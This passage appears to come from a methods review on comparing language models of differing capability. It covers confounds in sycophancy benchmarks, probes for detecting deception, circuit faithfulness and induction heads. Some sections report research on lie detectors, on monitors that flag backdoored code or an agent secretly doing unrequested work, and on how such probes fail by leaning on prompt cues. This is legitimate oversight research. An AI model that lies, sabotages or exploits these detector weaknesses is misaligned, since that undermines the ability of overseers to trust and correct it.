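Shared questions can favour the stronger model instead. Seo and colleagues graded difficulty by how many of three reference models answered a question correctly, which doesn't show how sure any other model is of the answer. A question near the limit of the weaker model's knowledge may be trivial for the stronger one. The stronger model would then look less sycophantic even if the two gave in equally often whenever they were equally sure. Shared questions also don't test the stronger model near the limit of its own knowledge, where it is most likely to give in.

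The set of questions that every model can answer shrinks as more models are compared. If ten models could each answer a random 70% of the questions, all ten could answer only about 3% of them. Real models tend to be able to answer the same questions, so the shared set would be larger, but most of the questions in it would be easy.

Reporting both designs shows how much the choice matters. The Pander Score excludes replies that its two judges interpret differently, so each model is scored on a slightly different set of prompts. Botas and colleagues rescored eight leading models on the prompts that all eight shared, about half of the total. The ranking on task prompts stayed the same, and on conversational prompts only three statistically tied models changed places. This suggests that the exclusions have little effect on the rankings, but a filter on knowledge could have a larger effect because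 it selects directly on difficulty.

Excluding a few questions can substantially change the result of a small study. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, changed where a formatting instruction appeared in a sycophancy test. The change raised Qwen2.5-3B's sycophancy rate by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it could answer correctly, and by 19.0 points on the 36 of those that Qwen3-4B could also answer correctly. On the other six, the rate must have fallen by about 14 points on average.

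A third option is to ask each model every question repeatedly without suggesting an answer, group the questions by how often that model answers correctly, and compare models within each group. The models would still be answering different questions, but with similar confidence, so deferring would be about equally reasonable for each.

### Confounding by the test's wording

Differences in what the prompts say can also distort a comparison. SycEval, the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues audited, uses objections of four strengths, from simple doubt to a made-up citation. It reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after (61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics questions) and attributed the difference to timing. But at the two weakest strengths, the early objection names an answer, while the late one only tells the model that it is wrong.

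Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. They measured the follow rate, which is how often the model's final answer matches the one the user has in mind, whether or not that answer is correct. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting earlier, with an answer named both times |
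|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | 45.7 | -14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 48.9 | -33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | 26.8 | -14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | 15.1 | 5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer had its largest effect, 49.5 points, on Llama's free-form answers at the weakest strength. At the two highest strengths, where SycEval names an answer in both conditions, naming one changed the rate by only a few points. With naming held fixed, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five rows.

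On multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-4B first answered correctly, it gave up the right answer 1.0% of the time when the user named an answer and 2.0% when the user named none. Its whole increase in changed answers came from questions it first got wrong, where it switched to the correct answer 42.4% of the time when the user named it, compared with 13.8% when the user named none. For Qwen2.5-3B, naming an answer made both kinds of change more common, and the share of right answers it gave up rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The gap between the two models on questions they first answered correctly is therefore 16.5 points when the user names no answer and 42.5 points when the user names one.

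The position of the formatting instruction can even change the direction of a comparison. Moving it from the user's objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in more often but lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8 points on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on free-form questions with identical wording. Moving the instruction then lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and made no detectable difference for Qwen3-4B. All the models in the audit were small, and the effects may differ in leading ones.

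Seo and colleagues found similar sensitivity when they presented the same wrong answer in 21 ways. Presenting it as an opinion shared by the user and the model ("We think the answer is") lowered average accuracy the most, by 29 points. Attributing it to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Models differ in how much they respond to such wording, so a sycophancy ranking based on one template could change with another, even if all the models had the same knowledge.

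## Probe accuracy across model sizes and training checkpoints

A probe's accuracy depends on several things besides what the model represents. It may still seem less affected by differences in ability than deception and sycophancy rates are, because probes read a model's activations instead of its answers.

To train a linear probe, a researcher first has to choose which activations it will read. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, for example, used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and averaged the activations over most of each response. This turns every example into one vector $h$, to which the probe assigns the score

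$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for deceptive responses and close to 0 for honest ones, and adds a penalty to keep the weights small.

A probe may do well on new examples because the activations encode deception. It may also have learned the task largely by itself, which is easier when it has more weights to fit, as it does in larger models ($h$ contains 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B). Or it may rely on cues in the text, such as an instruction to lie in the system prompt. Accuracy may also differ between models because one model encodes more of the facts behind the labels than another. Testing each model only on questions it can answer controls for this difference in knowledge, but the other problems need separate controls.

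### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task and defined

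$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with an extra hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still uses this definition of selectivity.

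Subtracting a baseline can reverse a ranking of two models. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on model A and 90% on model B, but with random labels it reaches 85% on A and 65% on B. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 10 points for A and 25 for B. Model A's higher accuracy may only mean that its activations make individual words easier to recognise.

Hewitt and Liang found such a reversal between two layers of ELMo. The table gives their results for linear probes, with the last column calculated from the others. The untrained network has random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors.

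| Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Share of the possible selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 85% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 90% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 90% |

The first layer has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than the second. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the first layer's selectivity could have reached at most 28.8 points, compared with 34.8 for the second. As a share of these maximums, the two layers' selectivities are tied. The second layer's advantage therefore depends on measuring selectivity as a simple difference between two accuracies, and it is safer to report both accuracies than selectivity alone.

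Probe accuracy on the untrained network is within a point of that on both trained layers, so a probe can get most of this accuracy from word identity alone. Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer must still have learned something about grammar, because it reaches about the same accuracy even though words are harder to identify from its activations.

Later researchers criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control is an unnaturally simple memory exercise, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in it but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a random model's activations, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. This undermines selectivity as a pure measure of the probe's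 capacity and means that researchers comparing models have to run the control separately on each one.

The control also has to randomise something that recurs in the test set. If every statement in a truth test gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements, and every model will score about 50%. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffled labels across whole sequences, and its average accuracy on a task with two possible answers stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, but subtracting 50 points from every model's probe accuracy can't change the models' ranking.

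*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer. A probe could do this from a state's position in the reasoning alone, by learning how often states at that position succeed. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which is a more demanding test than shuffling them across all positions. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they detect more than position.

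### What the text and the model's output already contain

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the model's activations are needed. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a probe for moral content in OLMo-2 1B was trained on three sentence constructions and scored 0.848 on a fourth. A classifier based only on which words appeared scored 0.598, so vocabulary explains little of the probe's success.

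Other probes have relied on cues that correlate with the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes and note that in several of the training sets the system prompt alone predicts the label. They built tests in which a common cue conflicts with the truth. In one, the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. In two other tests, the cues are how likely the model finds an answer and what its assigned character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

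Likelihood is a particular problem when comparing models because more capable models usually give true answers a higher probability. A probe that tracks likelihood would therefore become more accurate as capability increases, even if it detected nothing about honesty.

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, lists four checks to make before claiming that an internal safety signal helps:

- See whether the model's output already suffices, using its full set of output probabilities instead of one sampled answer.
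- Train a classifier on the input text with the same labels.
- Read the activations without asking the model for a verdict.
- Test the signal at the attack rate, review budget and costs expected in use.

Checking a model's output can make a probe redundant. In one of Erramilli's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was given requests for actions such as deleting a file, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. A monitor could block 10% of requests and send another 10% for review, and missing a deletion added more to the loss than missing a read. With each score weighted by the severity of the action, a probe had an average loss of 2.155 and a text classifier 2.032. Using the model's own preference for "block" over "allow" gave a loss of 1.744, almost as low as the 1.740 of a monitor given the right answers.

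A second test had the opposite result. The monitors had to distinguish honest programs from programs with a working backdoor, across 744 pairs. The table gives AUROCs. "Own output" is a classifier trained on the probabilities the model assigns to ten possible suspicion scores.

| Model | Probe, no verdict requested | Probe, verdict requested | Own output | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.830 | 0.868 |
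| Gemma 2 9B | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.913 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.936 | 0.977 | 0.940 | 0.868 |

Here the probes usually improve on both baselines, but ranking the models by probe score doesn't give a consistent order. Qwen3.5 ranks first and Qwen2.5 last when a verdict is requested, and the order reverses when it isn't. Subtracting the score of each model's own output from its verdict-probe score also reverses the order, with differences of 0.123 for Qwen2.5, 0.056 for Gemma and 0.037 for Qwen3.5. Qwen2.5 has the largest difference mainly because its own output scores so poorly. The difference can help someone decide whether a probe is worth installing on a particular model, but it doesn't show that Qwen2.5 represents backdoors best.

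The text classifier scores 0.868 for all three models because they read the same programs, so it can't change their order. Its score would vary only if each model wrote its own text.

The first check requires the model's full output because the option scores can reveal the correct label even when the model chooses the wrong answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example. A label $Z$ is 0 or 1, and a model scores option 0 at 0 and option 1 at $Z-2$, which is always negative. The model therefore always chooses option 0 and is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. A probe on its activations could be right on all of those errors, but so could anyone who read option 1's score, which is $-2$ when $Z$ is 0 and $-1$ when $Z$ is 1. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answer hasn't necessarily found information missing from the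 output.

The comparison used Pythia-1.4B on a task where the model has to recall which of several items the prompt paired with a name. On questions the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier on the final activations identified the right item 14.0% of the time, and a classifier on the output scores did so 18.1% of the time. A test of prediction quality found no detectable difference between the two, but with 20 training examples per item, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either.

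### Comparisons by model size

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained probes to detect responses that contradict information in the prompt. AUROC rose with the size of the Llama model:

| Model size | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| 3B | 0.989 | 1.1% |
| 8B | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| 70B | 0.995 | 0.5% |

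This comparison is fairly well controlled because the prompt supplies the facts, so differences in the models' knowledge matter little, and the text gives every model the same cues. Larger models may still encode those cues more clearly, and their probes have more weights.

The scores are also close to the maximum of 1. From 1B to 70B, AUROC rises by only 0.014, but the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls by almost three quarters. With scores this high, a few mislabelled examples can change a score by as much as the gap between two models. Every model scores above 0.98, so the test gives little evidence of how their probes would do on harder cases.

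Natarajan and colleagues show that near-perfect probe scores can hide poor generalization. When they trained and tested probes on the same kind of deception, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A standard probe trained only on simple facts, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 on the same ten datasets and scored 0.374 on one of them, which is worse than guessing.

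Testing probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception leaves more room for models to differ, but the results depend heavily on how the researcher trained the probe. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. On the dataset where the standard probe scored 0.374, the best alternative wording, chosen after seeing the results, reached 0.697. This increase is more than 20 times the gap between the 1B and 70B Llama models. If different wordings work best for two models, a comparison that uses only one wording could favour either model.

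*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared nine more recent models on a harder task: detecting when an AI agent is secretly working on something its user didn't ask for. All four probe designs scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. In the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, almost every probe improved with size.

Part of this gap may come from how well a model understands the follow-up question. The probes read its activations after a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models from 9B up. A probe may therefore score low on a small model because the model misunderstood the question, even if it represented the sabotage.

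The model's own answers also become more informative with size. In another test, a hint had led models to give answers that contradicted their beliefs. From Qwen3.5-9B up, the most flexible probe and the model's own yes-or-no preference both scored near the maximum. The probe had its lowest score on Qwen3.5-2B, but also its largest lead over the model's own preference.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested in *Did you lie?* whether the improvement is specific to methods that read activations. They prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that each model knew. Their four detectors were two probes, a method that used the model's output probabilities, and a language model that read the chain of thought. All four improved with capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Even if the models were independent, the confidence interval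 around 0.41 would run from about 0.05 to 0.67, so it isn't clear which detector improved fastest. But since two of the detectors don't read activations, better internal representations of lying can't be the whole explanation. More capable models may simply follow instructions to lie more consistently, which would make their lies easier to detect by any method.

### Readable early in training

Comparing checkpoints from one training run removes several of these problems. The model's architecture stays the same, so the probe always has the same number of weights, and the training recipe doesn't change between checkpoints. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared eight checkpoints for each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in Pythia, a suite of open models with public checkpoints. The checkpoints ran from step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, to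 the end at step 143,000.

Xun used four families of tasks to test whether the model picks the right answer in a plain template, among distracting cues, against a learned expectation, and despite interference from related but wrong material. For each of the 192 combinations of model size, checkpoint and task family, Xun measured how well a probe could read the answer, how well the model's output distinguished that answer, and whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changed the output.

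From step 1,000 onward, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 on the development data and at least 0.982 on the test data at every model size. The output score, which was the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong answer, improved much later. Its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 in the 12B model, from 0.569 to 0.896 in the 6.9B model and from 0.534 to 0.968 in the 2.8B model, while the 1B model levelled off near 0.71. Probe accuracy on these tasks therefore gives almost no information about a model's capability, because it was already near its maximum when the largest model's output was barely better than guessing.

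For the third measurement, Xun added a vector of length $\lambda$ along the probe's direction $\hat w$ to the activations at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda \hat w$$

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the effect on the answer margin was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random vectors of the same length. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one occurred in the 12B model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000.

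If the 48 results were independent and no edit had an effect, about two would fall outside that range by chance, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. The negative results cluster early in training, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Xun's registered hypotheses were about when each ability appears, not harmful edits, so this pattern needs a new test.

The results for those hypotheses were inconclusive. The onset of the abilities had no clear relationship with model size (slope 0.24, interval -0.60 to 0.87), and only three of the six sizes showed the same trend over training. About 35% of the individual series moved backwards. A registered side analysis found that larger models were harder to steer away from a learned expectation, but the interval (0.0006 to 0.291) barely excludes zero. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 found weaker effects in the same direction as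 the main results.

Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable. The results support the claim about readability for these tasks, but the tasks are controlled contrasts between answer formats, which are easy for a probe. A probe that scores 0.990 on a barely trained model may be detecting surface features of the text, and Xun can't test this against an untrained network because the checkpoints start at step 1,000. The probe's score is also near its maximum at the first checkpoint, which guarantees that the probe comes first in any ordering of the three measurements. The output measurement is a single margin, so a classifier on all the output scores might have found the answer earlier.

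On a harder target, however, probe accuracy depended on both model size and training, much as general capability does. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes on Pythia to recall one of six pairings from the prompt, where random guessing would be right 17% of the time. At 160M and 410M parameters, the probes stayed near that level throughout training. At 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, they rose to between 65% and 71%.

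### Readable and used

The lack of effect from Xun's edits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best direction for reading a property can be the wrong direction for changing it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $z$ is the answer and $n$ is unrelated noise. A probe along $(1,-1)$ recovers $z$ perfectly as $x_1 - x_2$. If the rest of the model uses $x_1 + x_2$, it depends on the answer, but an edit along $(1,-1)$ has no effect because it leaves that sum unchanged. An edit along $(1,0)$, the difference between the average activations for the two answers, would change the sum. Erramilli makes the same distinction and scores an estimate separately from the direction of the edit.

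The size of the edit is another problem. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction, which Xun calls headroom, grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over training. An edit of length 1 was about 26 times the typical value at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that the effects stayed flat over a range of edit strengths, but this addresses the problem only if the range included edits large enough to matter late in training.

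Xun proposes that the model encodes the answer more and more strongly in its activations while its output depends on that encoding less and less. The evidence is that the effect of a unit edit, divided by headroom, was at most 0.11% at the end of training in the three largest models. But headroom grew by a factor of 57 in the 12B model, so the ratio would have fallen by that factor even if the edit's effect had never changed. The effect was also too small to measure reliably. At the end of training, it works out to about 0.002 for the 12B model, where typical random edits had effects of about 0.033.

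Ravulapalli and Chadha used much larger edits, half the length of the whole activation vector, pointing from the model's wrong answer towards the one the probe had read. On Pythia-1.4B, these edits repaired 1.9% of the wrong answers early in training and 66.8% at the end, when edits of the same length in a wrong direction repaired only 7.7%. On Pythia-6.9B, the share repaired rose from 15.8% to 51.1%. At the final checkpoint, the edits also raised the 1.4B model's accuracy over all questions from 32% to 75%, so they fixed more answers than they broke. Probe directions can therefore change the output of trained Pythia models, at least with this task and this size of edit.

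These results still don't show when the model became steerable, because the later edits also had better targets. To separate the two, Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the edits with the correct answer as the target:

| Pythia-1.4B, training step | Repaired, probe's answer as target | Repaired, correct answer as target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 of 324 | 9 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 56 of 298 | 239 of 298 |
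| 143,000 | 174 of 271 | 241 of 271 |

By step 8,000, the right edit fixed 80% of errors, and most of the later improvement probably came from the probe choosing better targets. In the 6.9B model, both kinds of edit improved substantially after step 8,000.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the unedited model uses the same direction, because a large edit can create an effect that doesn't occur naturally. Deleting a single direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the activations, and *Refit the Probe* argues that doing so doesn't test whether the model needs that information. Ablating whole attention heads removes more, but it can damage unrelated behaviour.

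Post-training can change what a probe detects without an equal change in the model's output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked signs that OLMo models recognise when they are being tested. Post-training strengthened the signal a probe could read more than it strengthened the link between that signal and the model's statements that it was being tested. A researcher who compared only probe scores from before and after post-training would overestimate how much more openly the later model reports that it is being tested.

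Measured changes in accuracy also depend on whether the probe is retrained at each checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe to the original OLMo model, and its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% during reinforcement learning on code. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe. Checkpoint labels also need checking, because Xun found that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights under different step numbers, which would make any measurement look perfectly stable over those steps.

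## Circuit strength under matched compute and matched accuracy

Circuit measurements avoid one weakness of probes, which can detect information that a model never uses. But circuit faithfulness still depends on how well the model does the task, because the denominator of the faithfulness score shrinks as the full model's margin for the right answer shrinks. If the fully overwritten model has a margin of 0, a circuit whose margin is 0.2 below the full model's has a faithfulness of 0.95 when the full model's margin is 4 and 0.60 when it is 0.5.

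### How the ratio changes with the margin

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) provide a real example in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John and searched for a new circuit at several points during training. They also ran the circuit that earlier researchers had found in the original model. The table gives each circuit's shortfall from the full margin and, in brackets, the share of the margin it reproduces. The figures for the old circuit in the fine-tuned models are calculated from the published figures.

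| Passes through the training data | Full model's margin | Circuit found in that model | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3.5 | 0.46 (87%) | 0.46 (87%) |
| 1 | 6.32 | 0.10 (98.4%) | 1.30 (79%) |
| 10 | 15.51 | 0.25 (98.4%) | 1.73 (89%) |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.18 (99.3%) | 0.59 (98%) |

Errors of 0.10 and 0.25 both give a ratio of 98.4%. After 100 passes of fine-tuning, the original circuit misses the margin by a larger amount than it did before, yet its ratio rises from 87% to 98%. Matching the models on accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because the margin can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%.

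Fine-tuning did strengthen parts of the circuit. One attention head that had mostly served as a backup took on the main role, and its direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The evidence for the strengthening is this increase, not the ratio. The newly found circuits also grew during training, from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model, and a larger circuit usually reproduces more of the model's behaviour.

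To avoid depending on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes and take the area between the resulting curve and 1, so a lower score is better. On easy science questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.04 with each of two circuit-search methods, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.11 with one and 0.30 with the other. The gap is therefore 0.07 or 0.26, depending on the method. Greater competence doesn't explain Gemma's better scores, since Llama answers 93% of these questions correctly and Gemma 79%.

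The choice of summary metric can even reverse a comparison. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of ranking the components of Qwen3-1.7B for a grammar task. Circuits built from the first ranking reproduce much of the behaviour even when they are very small. Circuits built from the second reproduce none of it until they include about 1% of the candidate components, and then they overshoot the full model. The second ranking scores higher on the plain area under the curve (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scores higher when small circuits are given more weight (0.76 to 0.59).

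### Missing circuits and rival circuits

Researchers usually look for a circuit only in models that can do the task. Mueller and colleagues report no circuit scores for GPT-2 Small on simple multiple-choice questions about colours or on the easy science questions, because it got only 6% and 3% of them right. Only Llama has a score for arithmetic, because GPT-2 can barely do it, and Gemma and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into separate digits, which doesn't suit the method. All four models have scores on only one natural task, completing the sentences about Mary and John, and Llama is the least accurate at it.

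The set of models used to compare circuits is therefore selected for task accuracy. A missing score doesn't mean that a model's circuit has zero strength, and a correlation between capability and circuit strength among the models with scores may not hold for those that failed the task.

Even a model that does the task perfectly may have no single circuit to measure. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for a set of connections that could complete the Mary-and-John sentences with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance,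 although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46.

In 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, but almost none would by chance. Those 11 connections alone complete over 90% of the sentences correctly, and three of them alone complete 86.7%.

But the model doesn't need any single one of those three connections. Removing one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The three connections form a single chain from input to output, so cutting one should already break it, and it isn't clear why a second cut lowers accuracy so much more. When Chen and colleagues divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they also found working circuits for each group that used none of the three.

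The number of rival circuits a search finds depends partly on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches with a different method. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when a circuit only had to favour the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stricter requirement only makes the method look stable. But a requirement that rules out more alternatives seems better for comparing models.

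If a researcher finds one circuit in each of two models, a difference in size or faithfulness may depend on which of many possible circuits each search happened to find. Repeating the search in each model would show whether the difference between the models is larger than the variation within each.

### What a circuit can do and what the model needs

Faithfulness measures how much a circuit can do when the rest of the model is overwritten. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separately measure how much the model needs the circuit, by overwriting the circuit and leaving everything else alone. They call this score kill. If $\mathcal{N}\setminus\mathcal{C}$ is the model with only the circuit overwritten,

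$$\text{kill} = \frac{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\mathcal{N}\setminus\mathcal{C})}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose two models each have a margin of 4, and in each the circuit alone reaches 3, so faithfulness is 0.75. Overwriting the circuit lowers the first model's margin to 1, so its kill score is also 0.75. In the second model, other components compensate and the margin falls only to 3.2, so its kill score is 0.20. Both measures divide by the full model's margin, so kill scores are just as unstable as faithfulness in models that barely do the task.

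GPT-2 Small has backups of this kind. When researchers disable the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads start doing it. In a standard removal test, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the main heads 0.14, because the backups compensated when the main heads were removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held other components at their normal values to prevent this compensation, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. A low kill score can therefore mean either that the circuit does little or that other components compensate for its loss.

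A high kill score is also ambiguous, because removing a circuit may damage components that many tasks share. For four of five tasks on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuit found by one search method hurt the target task about as much as removing the best methods' circuits. But for three tasks, removing that method's circuit hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the target. Researchers should check what else removing a circuit damages before attributing a behaviour to it.

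### Induction heads at equal compute

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested whether training a model to show more of a mechanism also makes the model depend on it more. The mechanism was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harlan Voss" and "Harlan" appears again, an induction head attends to what followed the name last time and makes "Voss" more likely. Earlier work linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

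They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, in four versions of each size. They trained one version only on natural text. For the other three, they added synthetic snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens, which were in the same order for one version, in reverse order for another, and in either order at random for the third. Snippets preceded half of the natural passages at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All versions of a given size used equal compute because they had the same number of training updates, with the same number of tokens in each.

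To score a head, Sabry and Belz gave the model a random sequence of 500 tokens twice in a row. Let $A_i$ be the share of its attention that the head, at token $i$ of the second copy, pays to token $i+1$ of the first copy. The score is

$$\frac{1}{499}\sum_{i=1}^{499} A_i$$

averaged over 50,000 sequences. A head that always looks at the right token scores 1. The score records only where the head looks, so it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that head.

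At the two smaller sizes, the copying snippets moved induction heads two or three layers earlier and slightly increased their number. The opposite happened at 1 billion parameters, where Sabry and Belz counted 12 heads with a positive score in the ordinary model and 6 in the forward-copying version. Their claim that the snippets reliably increase induction-head activity therefore doesn't fit their largest models.

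To find out what the models needed, they switched off the top-scoring induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. They describe the selected heads as the top 2%, but with only 12 to 24 heads per layer and a minimum of one, this means one head per layer at every size. Performance is the average over 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten worked examples in each prompt. These are the results for the largest models:

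| Training text | Intact score | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 20.0 | -19.5% | -4.0% | 14.1 |
| With forward copying | 15.2 | -14.5% | -2.6% | 14.9 |
| With backward copying | 14.7 | -12.9% | +0.7% | 14.9 |
| With both | 14.9 | -8.7% | -4.0% | 14.9 |

The ordinary model lost the largest share of its performance, as it did at the two smaller sizes. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text concentrates in-context learning in a few heads that the model needs, while the snippets spread it over heads that can replace one another.

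The smallest models are weak evidence for this. Removing random heads raised the ordinary model's score by 17.0%, but its intact score was only 5.3, so the change was 0.9 points. Its score on a typical task varied by about as much between random seeds. As with circuit faithfulness, dividing by a small number makes a minor fluctuation look large.

At 1 billion parameters the scores are high enough to avoid this, but the models weren't equally competent. The ordinary model predicted held-out natural text better, with a perplexity of 14.1 against 14.9, a gap of 0.055 in loss per token. Going from the ordinary 0.5-billion model to the ordinary 1-billion one lowered loss by 0.126, so the snippets raised the larger model's loss by over two fifths of that amount. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the snippets displaced natural text, which may account for some of the results.

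A difference in competence could produce much of the gap by itself. Suppose every model gets 9 points on these tasks from general habits, without learning anything from the examples, and induction heads supply a third of the remaining points. Removing the heads would cost a model that scores 20 about 3.7 points, or 18%, and a model that scores 15 only 2 points, or 13%. Those drops are close to the measured ones for the ordinary model and for two of the three others, even though the heads do the same share of the in-context learning in both cases. (The version that saw both kinds of snippet lost only 8.7%, which this wouldn't explain.)

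Sabry and Belz ran a test that could help check this. They scrambled the answers in the worked examples, which lowered the scores of the larger models but not the smallest ones. The score with scrambled examples is a rough estimate of what a model can do without learning from the examples. Subtracting that score before calculating the percentages would make the comparison fairer.

The induction heads also don't account for all of the ordinary model's lead. With its top heads removed, it would score about 16.1, still higher than every other version with its heads intact. The four versions scored almost the same on 14 standard benchmarks, from 23.6 to 24.3, when given three examples before answering.

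### Equal accuracy with different activations

Matching models on accuracy addresses the difference in competence more directly, but the matched models can still differ in many other ways. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, showed this with small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

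A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion. Mutlu then compared their activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA considers how similar the activations for each pair of images are, and it measures how well the two networks agree about which images are alike. It equals 1 if they agree perfectly, even if the individual units in the two networks do different jobs. The difference score averages CKA over two layers:

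$$1 - \frac{\text{CKA}_{\text{layer 1}} + \text{CKA}_{\text{layer 2}}}{2}$$

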